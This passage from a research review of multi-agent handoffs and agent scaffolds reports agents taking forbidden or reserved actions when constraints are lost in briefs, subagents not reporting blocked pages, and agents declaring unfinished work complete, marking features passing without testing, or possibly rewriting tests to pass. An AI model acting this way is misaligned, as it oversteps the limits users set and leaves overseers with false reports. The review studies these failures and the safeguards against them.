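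The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers designed each condition to push the handoff in a particular direction. They told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so an executor that read "a formality" and sent the summary was following instructions. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning took a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs, while GPT-5.4-mini never did.

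### Repairing the handoff

Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened, and gave each to two executors. With the handoffs unchanged, the executors took a forbidden action 85.2% of the time and recognised the constraint only 6.2% of the time. When the researchers restored all four parts of the condition, the executors recognised the constraint 99.2% of the time and took no forbidden actions.

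The instruction to stop accounted for most of the effect. In a related test with freshly written handoffs, adding only that instruction cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only a description of the missing approval cut it to 73.4%. A brief should therefore specify that the option stays off until the manager approves it, because "approval is pending" leaves the next agent to decide whether the missing approval matters.

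Telling the executor to check for authorisation also worked, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6% even though the handoffs were still weakened. But any later agent that relied on the same handoff would need the same instruction.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between vague and explicit wording. They gave GPT-5-mini a private fact, with or without a rule about sharing it, and asked it to write something for an audience that should not see the fact. It disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 cases when there was no rule, and in 35 when the rule was "use discretion". A polite request that named the action to avoid, "please consider not disclosing", reduced the number to six, and an explicit ban reduced it to two.

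The same researchers tested which parts of a conversation survive a short summary, scoring survival from 0 to 1, where 1 means everything survived intact. When GPT-5-mini had to summarise in 25 words, the score for rules about using information fell from 0.954 to 0.690, while the score for the facts themselves stayed above 0.99. Two other models lost more of the rules. A very short brief may therefore be riskier for requirement 6, which restricts the work, than for requirement 1, which names a thing to build.

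### Findings that never reach the decision

Handoffs can also lose what an agent discovers during the work. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this with a bank's checks on its customers. In one scenario, a customer's name matches that of a politician on a watch list. An agent finds that the date of birth and nationality differ, which clears the customer. If this finding doesn't reach whoever makes the decision, the bank escalates the case unnecessarily. In another scenario, an agent discovers a company's hidden owner. If that fact is lost, the bank fails to escalate a case that it should.

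The study compared a single agent, a pipeline of three agents, and an orchestrator with subagents. The table shows how many of the discovered facts disappeared when they had to pass through two handoffs between agents.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

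With Qwen, the orchestrator set-up discovered more facts than the single agent but delivered only four to the decision.

The rise from 0% to 85% is less informative than it looks. A single agent has no handoffs, so its loss is zero by definition, even if it ignores a fact in its own context. The 26 facts came from variations on two scenarios. A program searched for particular words to check whether each fact survived, so it may have missed some paraphrases. Only eight of the 596 runs in the main comparison handled the whole case correctly, so the single agents nearly always failed too.

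One 32-billion-parameter model is also a poor basis for a general rate. A larger experiment, *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found more losses with the stronger model, the opposite of what the much lower losses with gpt-4.1-mini suggest. In its 600 office tasks, users asked for preparatory work and reserved certain actions for their own approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter without faxing it. When every agent was GPT-5.6 Sol, the restriction was missing or weaker in the instructions that reached the agent doing the work in 44.7% of runs, compared with 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. About 92% of Sol's losses happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task.

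Sol usually avoided reserved actions even without the restriction. Under a supervisor, all-Sol teams took a reserved action in 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led and Nano agents did the work, the rate was 24.9%. A company that tested only Sol agents would see little sign of the problem, which could appear when it gave the routine work to a cheaper model.

### Failures that never reach the orchestrator

In the gift-wrap example, both subagents completed the tasks in their briefs. A subagent can also fail without the orchestrator finding out. Stojanovska and colleagues gave four models questions that asked for several separate facts, such as the release years of five books. Either a single agent searched the web for all the facts, or an orchestrator assigned each fact to a subagent and received only the subagent's final answer.

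In one run, the orchestrator told a subagent to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent, which didn't mention this in its reply. The orchestrator repeated the request, and the site blocked the next attempt too. A single agent would have seen the error and could have tried another source.

When a website blocked access during a search for a fact, single agents still answered correctly about 73% of the time. Accuracy fell to 54% when the orchestrator had to delegate, and to 52% when it could choose whether to delegate. The questions differed between these groups, so hidden errors may not explain the whole gap.

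Asking subagents to report inaccessible pages gave mixed results. On recent growth figures, GPT-5's accuracy when it had to delegate rose from 35% to 44%, still far below the 89% it achieved alone, while gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. The contents of a report may matter more than a general instruction to mention problems. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) removed different parts of subagents' reports in a test on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents. Success fell when the reports omitted any one of the current state, the change the subagent was requesting or the supporting evidence. Omitting the evidence caused the largest drop.

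Some wrong answers came from errors in the brief. A user asked when the novel *The Night We Met* came out, and GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with that title. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, but the novel came out in 2026. As in the gift-wrap example, the subagent followed the brief and the user didn't get what they wanted. This case is a failed attempt, though, because the system worked on the request and got it wrong.

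### When delegation is worth it

The main argument for delegation is that a subagent gets a fresh, short context and a narrower job. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, set this benefit against the information lost in handoffs. In their model, the chance of completing a job is

success = e^−(sum of step losses + sum of handoff losses)

The loss for a step is −ln(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the chance that the step fails. The logarithm makes losses add instead of multiply.

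Their illustration is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. The loss for each step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in context, so the agent becomes less reliable as its context fills. Each handoff adds 300 tokens to the next agent's context and a loss of 0.02. If a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, the formula gives these success rates:

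| Transactions | One agent throughout | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 16% |

Splitting the work makes little difference on the short job. It is clearly better at 20 transactions, but that advantage would disappear if each handoff had about a 9% chance of ruining the job.

Anchan and Sen chose those figures for illustration, but they also ran a ledger test with one model. The divided system did better at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100 steps). Each agent handed its work to the next, so the test did not cover an orchestrator that splits a request into parallel parts.

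Delegation could save less context on Stojanovska's short, independent questions. Averaged over models and question sets, mandatory delegation and a single agent both scored 77% on older facts, but on recent facts delegation scored 66% and the single agent 75%.

In Xu's office tasks, teams under a supervisor completed all the required steps in 97.1% of tasks, compared with 85.1% for single agents. But the teams also took reserved actions, which users had told them not to take, in 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.4% for single agents.

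The way the work is divided also matters. Anchan and Sen cite a study in which an expert-designed division raised GPT-5's score on a long-context task from 57.0 to 96.5. In the same study, six automated systems for dividing work usually did worse than a simple method that took several answers from one model. The researchers divided the work themselves in WideSWE's separate runs.

### Handoffs that list each requirement

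A structured handoff replaces free prose with fixed fields. In Sun's experiment, compression that kept such fields deactivated 27.8% of constraints and led to no forbidden actions. Compression across several handoffs without these fields deactivated 97.2% of constraints and led to forbidden actions in 31.9% of runs.

Fields do not help if they leave out or misstate the requirement. Wang's team gave agents a field listing who was allowed to see each fact. With a correct list, GPT-5-mini disclosed nothing in 48 attempts. It disclosed the fact in 11 attempts when 30% of the labels were wrong, and in 44 when the list reversed the permissions.

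In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a record that lists each requirement with an exact quote from the user's request and a rule that a program can check. For requirement 6, the entry would quote the developer's sentence and add the rule "if the option is on, the manager's approval must be on file". A program discards any entry whose quote does not appear in the request, then checks the final decision against every remaining rule. If the decision breaks one, the agent gets a chance to correct it. If the correction also fails, the system takes no action.

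The tasks were artificial requests about things like IT access, each with three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements. At least one requirement affected both subagents' settings, as the cancellation rule did in the gift-wrap request. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 48 tasks with no attempt to tamper with the handoffs.

| Handoff and final check | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
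|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured list, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Structured list, checked by a model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Quotes and rules, checked by a program | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |

The record and its check prevented most of the bad decisions, mainly by making the system refuse to act. They produced only two more correct decisions than the structured list without a check.

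Most of the remaining risk was in writing the record. Qwen captured 85.1% of the requirements correctly, and the final check cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the record. When the researchers supplied a perfect record, no decision broke a requirement, although 39.6% of runs still ended without a decision. Checking quotes against the request catches invented requirements but not omitted ones. If the orchestrator left the cancellation rule out of the record, the gift-wrap job would pass.

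Two other models did slightly worse with a version of the record that also guarded against tampering than with the structured list. Without any tampering, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 11.1% of tasks with the record and 2.8% with the list, while gemma-4-12b did so in 16.7% and 8.3%. Each difference is only three tasks and could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to expect every model to benefit. The method also works only for requirements that a program can check.

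It may be simpler to include the original request in the handoff. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, did this when one coding agent took over another's unfinished work. With the original prompt and the partly changed code, a Qwen agent solved 46.4% of tasks. Adding free-form notes from the first agent raised this to 51.4%, and adding structured notes raised it to 50.8%, but neither gain was statistically clear. Both kinds of notes roughly halved the number of actions and tool results the second agent needed. Because every agent had the original prompt, the experiment could not show whether structured notes prevent requirements from being lost.

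Xu and colleagues also had a separate agent read the original request before the team began and write a rule for each available tool. A program then checked every tool call against those rules, regardless of the briefs. This reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models, but lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points. Passing the rules from agent to agent worked much less well because the agents kept tightening them, and in the worst case blocked more than half of the calls the task required.

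The test automatically approved every confirmation request, so its completion figures exclude any delay while a real user decides. Checking tool calls would also help enforce requirement 6 more than requirement 5. A program can block the call that switches gift wrapping on too early, but if no agent writes the refund code, there is no call to check.

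## A feature list that starts as all failing: Anthropic's scaffold for long projects

A written list can expose an omission like the missing gift-wrap refund, because the refund has an entry even if no one works on it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold that relies on such a list for projects lasting hours or days. It is Justin Young's account of engineering experience, and it gives no success rates and doesn't compare runs with and without the list.

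### Declaring a half-built project finished

Young's example is a request to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The job doesn't fit in one context window, so the scaffold runs a series of sessions, each of which begins with no memory of the earlier ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 had only a one-line request like this, it failed in two ways. Often it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that earlier sessions had made progress, and declare the job done.

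A new session can easily make the second mistake because the files and the running app show only the features that have already been built. Its only other guide is the request for a copy of claude.ai, which a chat website with a dozen working features arguably satisfies.

### More than 200 features, all failing

The remedy works like this:

1. The first session expands the request into a file of more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and a status of failing. It also writes a script that starts the app, a progress log and a first commit in Git, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
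2. Each later session reads the log, the Git history and the feature list. It starts the app and checks that the basics still work, for example by opening a chat, sending a message and waiting for a reply.
3. It picks the most important unfinished feature and works only on that one.
4. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would.
5. If the feature works, the session changes its status to passing, commits the code and adds a summary to the log.

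Anthropic calls the first session the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents. They have the same system prompt and tools, and differ only in their initial prompt.

This invented entry covers the refund that the orchestrator left out of both briefs in the gift-wrap example:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Cancelling gift wrapping refunds the charge and returns the paper to stock",
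  "steps": [
    "Note how many sheets of wrapping paper are in stock",
    "Place an order with gift wrapping",
    "Cancel the wrapping on the order page",
    "Check that the refund equals the wrapping charge",
    "Check that the stock is back to the first number"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every entry starts as `false`, so the list is accurate before any work begins and stays accurate for any feature that nobody touches. A new session may see a shop that looks finished, but it also sees the entries that are still `false` and has to ignore or change them to declare the job done. A progress log alone wouldn't show the missing features, because it records only what sessions did.

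A `false` entry, like a failed test, can mean that the agent dropped the requirement or that it tried and failed. Someone has to check the log and the Git history to tell which.

Later sessions may change only the `passes` field. Suppose a session gets the refund working but can't get the stock count right. If it could edit the whole entry, it could delete the last step, shorten the description to "Cancelling gift wrapping refunds the charge", and then truthfully mark the entry as passing. The prompt therefore tells the model that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Anthropic chose JSON because it found that the model was less likely to inappropriately overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file.

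A model can still disobey a prompt, but a script could enforce the limit by rejecting any edit to the file that changes anything other than a status. In a course on working with Claude, Anthropic recommends a similar safeguard for bug fixes. The agent first writes a test that reproduces the bug. A hook (a script the scaffold runs automatically) then stops the agent from editing that test while it works on the fix.

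Even an honestly reported status can be wrong if the test behind it is poor. Young found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It would run unit tests, which check small pieces of code, or send a request to the server, but not notice that the feature failed for a user. Claude did much better when it was given browser tools and told to test as a person would. But the tools couldn't show Claude the browser's own alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

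### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published a second design in *Harness design for long-running application development*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so the earlier scaffold cleared the context and started fresh sessions from written notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the new scaffold could run the whole build as one continuous session with compaction. But agents still praised their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre.

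The new scaffold divides the job between three agents:

- The **planner** expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It mostly leaves out technical detail, because a mistake there would carry over into the code.
- The **generator** builds the app in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification.
- The **evaluator** clicks through the running app and grades each sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of problems.

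Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". A shorter specification and these detailed contracts replace the single list of 200 entries. For a program that makes retro video games, the specification had 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for the level editor.

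The generator still reviews its own work, but a separate evaluator now decides whether that work passes. In early runs, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it did find real problems, it convinced itself they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer who built the scaffold read the evaluator's logs and revised its prompt over several rounds before it graded reasonably, and it still missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

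The post makes one direct comparison, between a single agent and the full scaffold, each building the game maker. The single agent's app looked right, but the characters in a game didn't respond to the controls. The scaffold's app produced a playable game, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. The scaffold's run cost more than 20 times as much and, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* (2026), took six hours.

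With only one run of each, we can't tell how much of the difference came from luck or from the extra spending. The comparison is also weak evidence about omission, because the single agent built a play mode and got it wrong rather than leaving it out.

The engineer then removed parts of the scaffold to see which ones mattered. Removing many at once made performance worse, and the engineer couldn't tell why, so they began removing one part at a time. Without the planner, the generator started building straight away and produced an app with fewer features. The sprints were unnecessary with Claude Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for over two hours without them. But that model came out during the tests, and the post describes the effects of each removal without scoring them.

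The clearest evidence of dropped requirements comes from the version without sprints, in which the evaluator checked the app after the generator had finished building. The user asked for a full music production program in the browser, and the run took about four hours and cost $124. In its first review, the evaluator praised the design but found that the app lacked clip dragging on the timeline and control panels for the instruments, both of which the specification explicitly required. In the second review, the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and users still couldn't split a clip. The generator left these features out even though it had a full specification and tested its own work.

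A quick inspection would also miss that a record button does nothing, because the feature appears to exist. The fault would show up if the entry's test steps included playing the recording back.

### To-do tools inside a coding agent

Many coding agents keep a shorter list during a single run. In OpenDev, as Bui describes it, the agent has separate tools to write the list, update an item, mark an item as done and display everything. Each item has a title, a description and a status of "to do", "doing" or "done". Only one item can be "doing" at a time, so starting another returns the first to "to do". The display shows the current item first, then the remaining work.

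When the agent finishes, it can call a completion tool with a summary and a status of success or failure. This lets the scaffold distinguish a deliberate stop from a run that reached its maximum number of rounds. If items are still open, the scaffold rejects the call and lists them. It also sends a reminder if the agent tries to stop by replying without a tool call.

Bui added these reminders because agents in long sessions stopped following their original instructions, including the instruction to finish every item. The reminders are sent as user messages, which worked better than system messages. They arrive just before the model selects its next action, which is similar to the timing that worked best for people in the Phaser task. Bui reports that the reminders solved premature completion but gives no figures.

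The scaffold gives at most two of these reminders per run. If the agent still tries to stop after that, OpenDev lets it. Without a cap, some reminders appeared in every round and the agent got stuck responding to them. The list can therefore delay a false completion claim but can't prevent one.

The table compares the three designs.

| | 2025 feature list | 2026 design | OpenDev to-do list |
|---|---|---|---|
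| Who writes it | The first session | The planner, then the generator and evaluator together | The working agent, or a planning subagent with the user's approval |
| How to test an item | Steps in each entry | Criteria in the sprint contract | No test required |
| Who marks it as done | The session that built the feature | The evaluator | The main agent |
| If work remains | The next session finds the failing entries | The generator receives the evaluator's findings | The agent receives up to two reminders |

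### Ways a list can fail

**A requirement is missing from the list.** If the agent never adds the changelog line to OpenDev's list, the list won't keep the run open for it. The scaffold may even lead the agent to stop before writing the line, because it prompts the agent to finish once every listed item is done.

Anthropic's editing rule also prevents a later session from adding a feature that the first one overlooked, since it may change only the status of existing entries. The later session could mention the feature in the progress log, but the next session chooses its work from the list. A better rule might let sessions add entries but not delete or rewrite them.

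A feature-list item can be too coarse. An agent that has fixed only the checkout page and the invoice generator may tick "update everything that calls `shipping_cost`" in good faith. One entry for each known caller would make this less likely, but detailed entries take longer to write and test, and 27 criteria would be too many for every small change.

**The agent ticks an item without doing the work.** OpenDev's prompt tells the agent never to skip an item and to mark it complete "if work was done implicitly". This is reasonable because one edit can satisfy two items, but it also lets the agent tick the documentation item without opening the page if it believes an earlier edit covered it. The prompt tells the agent to create the list only once, but the tool that creates the list can also replace all of it, so an agent could satisfy the reminders by writing a shorter list.

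*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project whose log suggests how often instructions to verify fail. The agent had to record its own mistakes. Of the 64 incidents, 31 involved putting speed ahead of verification, for example by declaring a fix complete without restarting the server. In 19, the agent broke a rule that it could explain and that the developer had already corrected it for breaking. These are one agent's reports from one project, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

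**A passing status can go out of date.** A later change can break a feature that genuinely passed its test, as Feng and colleagues found, and a list doesn't change the status back on its own. Anthropic's check at the start of each session would catch a broken chat window but could easily miss a broken refund. Prohibitions have the same problem. An agent can confirm early on that `legacy_rates.py` is unchanged, but it could still edit the file later, so the item isn't complete until the run ends.

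### Who should write the list and who should tick it

For the original shop request, the safest feature list is the developer's own eight sentences. They are already separate, and rewriting them could weaken a requirement, as sometimes happens in handoffs. The agent can add smaller items under each sentence as it learns more about the code.

When a planner expands a one-line request into a feature list, the list may include things the user never asked for. The game-maker request named four features, while the planner's specification had 16, including sound effects and links for sharing games. Anthropic had told the planner to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features. An agent that skips one of the planner's additions hasn't dropped anything the user requested, so counting unfinished entries would overstate the omissions unless the list records which entries came from the user.

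The user should read the list before the work starts, when adding a missing item takes one line. OpenDev has a similar step, in which a planning subagent writes a plan and the user approves it or asks for changes. The scaffold then copies the plan's steps into the to-do list. But Bui describes these as implementation steps, which are not the same as requirements. The agent can complete the step "rewrite `shipping_cost`" without making the function return an error for countries the shop doesn't ship to.

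Where a test can show whether a requirement is met, a program should set its status, using tests that the working agent can't edit. The program can check that `legacy_rates.py` is unchanged at the end of the run and that the changelog has a new line. Another agent or a person has to read the documentation page to check it.

A separate evaluator is usually a better judge than the agent that did the work, but it adds cost. Anthropic found the evaluator worthwhile for work at the edge of the model's ability and unnecessary for work the model already did reliably. In OpenDev, subagents can't use the to-do tools, so the main agent may have to mark an item done from a subagent's summary, and it should look at the changed files before it does.

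As in the gift-wrap example, whoever ticks off the items also needs the original request. The generator and evaluator could both overlook the refund when they agree on a sprint contract. If the evaluator compares the contract with the user's own words, it may catch the omission before the generator writes any code.

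## Testing whether plans and to-do lists help: ablations of agent scaffolds

An ablation tests a component by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without that component. Suppose an agent attempts the shop request 100 times with a to-do list and 100 times without one. If it leaves out the changelog line in 10 runs with the list and 30 without, the list probably helps. Neither Anthropic's account of its feature list nor Bui's account of OpenDev includes such a comparison.

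The result also depends on whether the researchers score each requirement or only the whole task. If the agent got the invoice wrong in all 200 runs, the success rate for the whole task would be zero with and without the list, and the improvement on the changelog would not show. Most ablations of planning tools report only whether the whole task passed.

### Removing the plan from a coding agent

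Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a simple scaffold with parts they could remove one at a time. Its planning component is a tool, `update_plan`, that stores a list of steps marked pending, in progress or completed. For tasks of about three or more steps, the model is prompted to write the list before doing anything else, keep exactly one step in progress and add new steps as it discovers them. A reminder on the first turn repeats the request for a plan, and the scaffold adds the current list to the model's input before every later turn. Unlike OpenDev, it does not reject a completion call while steps are unfinished.

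Removing the component takes away the tool, instructions and reminders together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. The researchers ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model and one Mistral model once on each task. The table shows the results on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Solved with plan | Solved without | Cost per task with plan | Cost without | No edit with plan | No edit without |
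|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | $0.09 | $0.02 | 27.8% | 68.6% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | $0.34 | $0.25 | 24.4% | 15.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | $2.33 | $3.31 | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | $3.14 | $4.65 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Only the smallest model's change in success is statistically clear. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same model solved 12 with the plan and 8 without it. The other three models each solved as many tasks without the plan as with it, or one or two more.

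Without a plan, the smallest model's median run on SWE-bench lasted five turns, compared with 40 with the plan, and more than two-thirds of its runs ended before it had edited any code. These runs dropped the fix the bug report asked for, so the "no edit" columns approximately count dropped requirements. With the plan, about 200 more of the 500 runs edited code, but most of that increase came from failed attempts. Only 58 more runs fixed the bug, while 145 more edited the code without fixing it.

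A judge model also labelled each failed run with the earliest stage that went wrong. Removing the plan raised the share of the smallest model's failures at file localisation (finding the right file) from 56.3% to 73.8%. Total failures rose from 374 to 432, so failures at this stage rose from about 210 to about 320. Failures at writing the fix fell from about 120 to about 80, because fewer runs got that far. The label doesn't distinguish a run that stopped after five turns from one that searched for a long time and chose the wrong file.

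By contrast, the 120-billion-parameter model ended more runs without an edit when it had a plan. The share was 15.6% without a plan and ranged from 16.6% to 24.4% with one, across five ways of managing the context. The size of the increase is uncertain, but it appeared in all five cases, so a list does not reliably keep an agent working.

The two strongest models worked for longer without a plan. The largest Nemotron's median run lasted 108 turns without one and 74 with one, and most of the extra turns were spent checking the code after an edit. With the plan, the cost fell by about 30% for this model and 32% for Mistral. Fan and colleagues consider much of the extra checking redundant, and it made no clear difference to success on these tasks. It might be more useful on the shop request, where it could reveal that the documentation was still unchanged.

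SWE-bench Verified can't settle that, because most of its reference solutions change only one file, so its tasks have few separate parts to lose.

### How closely agents follow a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested a fixed plan instead of a list that the agent writes. The open-source scaffold SWE-agent tells the model to fix a bug in four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers ran four models on 497 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with eight versions of the prompt:

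- the standard plan
- no plan
- the plan without the reproduction phase
- the plan without the validation phase
- the plan with the project's existing tests run at the start and the end
- the plan with a summary of the changes at the end
- the plan with the patch before the reproduction test
- the standard plan, repeated every five steps

Their compliance score is the geometric mean of the share of phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in order, and a penalty for phases outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding no extra phases. Its overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or 0.63, although it skipped half the plan. Coverage alone is therefore a better guide to omissions.

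The share of the plan's phases that models carried out varied widely, even when the scaffold repeated the plan every five steps. Devstral-small carried out at least 97%, DeepSeek-V3 about 80% and GPT-5 mini 71 to 75%. DeepSeek-R1 carried out 61% in runs that fixed the bug and 28% in the rest. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test, especially on easy bugs, and fixed many of them anyway. Skipping a phase is therefore different from dropping something the user asked for.

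Repeating the plan helped all four models fix more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories.

Removing the plan lowered success for every model. Success fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which followed much of the same workflow without instructions. It fell more for the DeepSeek models, which tended to go straight from finding the code to patching it and often skipped the tests. However, together the four models fixed 96 bugs without the plan that they had failed to fix with it. Only 31 of these remained after the researchers accounted for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the plan, written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the patch to pass that test.

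The researchers conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation. A to-do list without the changelog line is also an incomplete plan, so it could do similar harm. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are weaker evidence, because in 349 runs without the reproduction phase it produced tool calls that the scaffold couldn't read.

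In the version with a closing summary, the summary comes after the main goal, much like the changelog line. Devstral-small covered 99% of the five phases in the runs that fixed the bug, so it must rarely have left out the summary. At least one model can therefore carry out a last step that its standing instructions name.

### Displaying a task's status or enforcing it

An agent can be shown a list without the list affecting what it does. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested this with a simulated project assistant in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* The user's brief describes a project of 10 or 15 steps, such as choosing a supplier and placing an order. Some steps have to wait for others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and the number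 of the current request, so a program can score every action.

The researchers compared four ways of telling the agent where the project stood:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the brief and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** every user message ends with an accurate list showing the status of each step.
- **Directive gate:** the scaffold works out which step the user means and adds one instruction, for example to carry it out now or not to repeat it.
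- **Enforcement gate:** the scaffold adds the same instruction and also refuses to record a step that the user has cancelled, that is still waiting for another, or that the agent has already finished.

A project counts as a success only if the agent completes every required step exactly once and does nothing else. The table shows this joint success for 10-step and 15-step projects, with each figure based on 128 projects.

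| Set-up | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% / 32% | 38% / 50% | 80% / 63% |
| Checklist | 32% / 36% | 55% / 59% | 80% / 88% |
| Directive gate | 68% / 75% | 84% / 87% | 88% / 95% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% / 97% | 98% / 98% | 95% / 93% |

The checklist's gains for the smaller model could be due to chance. In one run, the larger model repeated a step after noting that the checklist marked it as done. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 84% with the checklist, compared with 69% with the transcript, and the gates raised this to 94% and 97%. Those figures come from only 32 projects, and the brief did not include an instruction to do each step only once.

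Agents that kept their own status list did better than agents that were given an accurate one. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70% of the 10-step projects and 79% of the 15-step projects with its own list, although nothing checked what it wrote. Writing down that a step is finished may influence a model more than reading it. But when Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of list on PM-Bench, agents given the accurate list did better. Liu and Gabriel had earlier found on the same benchmark that a ledger reduced false alarms but didn't help agents catch more due tasks.

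Most of these gains came from preventing unwanted work. The study counts omissions separately, as one of six kinds of error, but the most common error with the transcript was repeating a finished step. An enforcement gate can block a repeat, but it can't make an agent do something it has left out. Omissions were most of what remained. Qwen3-235B had 68 of them in 1,280 projects with the enforcement gate:

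- In 35 cases, the gate wrongly treated the step as blocked.
- In 17, the agent declined to carry out a step after an instruction to do it now.
- In 16, the agent tried but wrote the wrong code or request number.

Only the 17 refusals to act are clearly the agent's own omissions. The last 16 are failed attempts.

A gate can also cause omissions. When requests were reworded, the scaffold sometimes matched them to the wrong step. For example, it matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a different equipment purchase. It then reported the step as finished or blocked, so the agent left the work undone. Success fell from 92% to 58% with the directive gate and from 100% to 78% with the enforcement gate. Scores with the transcript and the checklist didn't clearly change, because the agent itself interpreted the new wording correctly.

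On other tests, how much enforcement helped depended on the kind of mistake. In simulated airline customer service, it raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54% by blocking changes that broke the airline's rules. It made no difference for the smaller model, which rarely attempted such changes. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to judge whether a task is due, the strictest gate refused about 22 of the smaller model's choices per simulated week, and 17 of those were correct. The model scored 55% with that gate and 63% with the transcript alone.

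### Listing every known constraint

In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler list, a reminder of everything the user had already ruled out. Their benchmark has 307 household tasks with constraints that the model doesn't know at the start. For example, someone who wants to remove the wrinkles from a suit might have no iron, or might dislike tools that produce a lot of heat. The model learns of a constraint only after proposing a plan that breaks it, and must then revise the plan.

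Averaged over ten models, models broke constraints they had already encountered about 0.8 times per task. About 18% of tasks ended early because a model kept repeating earlier violations without making any new ones.

For four models, the researchers then added all the disclosed constraints to the input at every turn. The share of tasks that ended with a plan that broke no constraints typically rose by 5 to 15%. But accuracy, which also requires the plan to work, rose by less than 3% for three of the four models.

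Without the list, Gemini 3.1 Pro already reached a plan that broke no constraint in 91% of tasks, but its accuracy was only 35%. Most of its failures were plans that broke no constraint but wouldn't have worked, for example because the tools couldn't produce the intended effect. A list can't do much to prevent these failures. The constraints are also mostly prohibitions, so the test measures whether a model keeps avoiding something, while a dropped requirement is usually an action the model never takes.

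### When a list helps

These results might be consistent if lists help when the model is weaker, the task is long or requirements emerge over time, but add little when a short request stays in view.

The last part fits the evidence well. Bug reports and command-line tasks stay in the model's input, and the plan did not raise success for any of the three larger models that Fan and colleagues tested. Vasileva also found no benefit from planning before writing a short text, where every requirement was in the prompt. The exception is the smallest Nemotron, which nearly doubled its success on the same bug reports when it had a plan. Without one, its runs usually stopped within a few turns, too early for it to have lost track of a long job. The plan seems to have helped by keeping the model working rather than by helping it remember.

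Lists can also help when requirements change during the work. In the projects that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the checklist raised the larger model's success by 17 percentage points with 10 steps, and AdaPlanBench found better compliance with constraints. Neither study found that the list helped every model or improved every measure of success.

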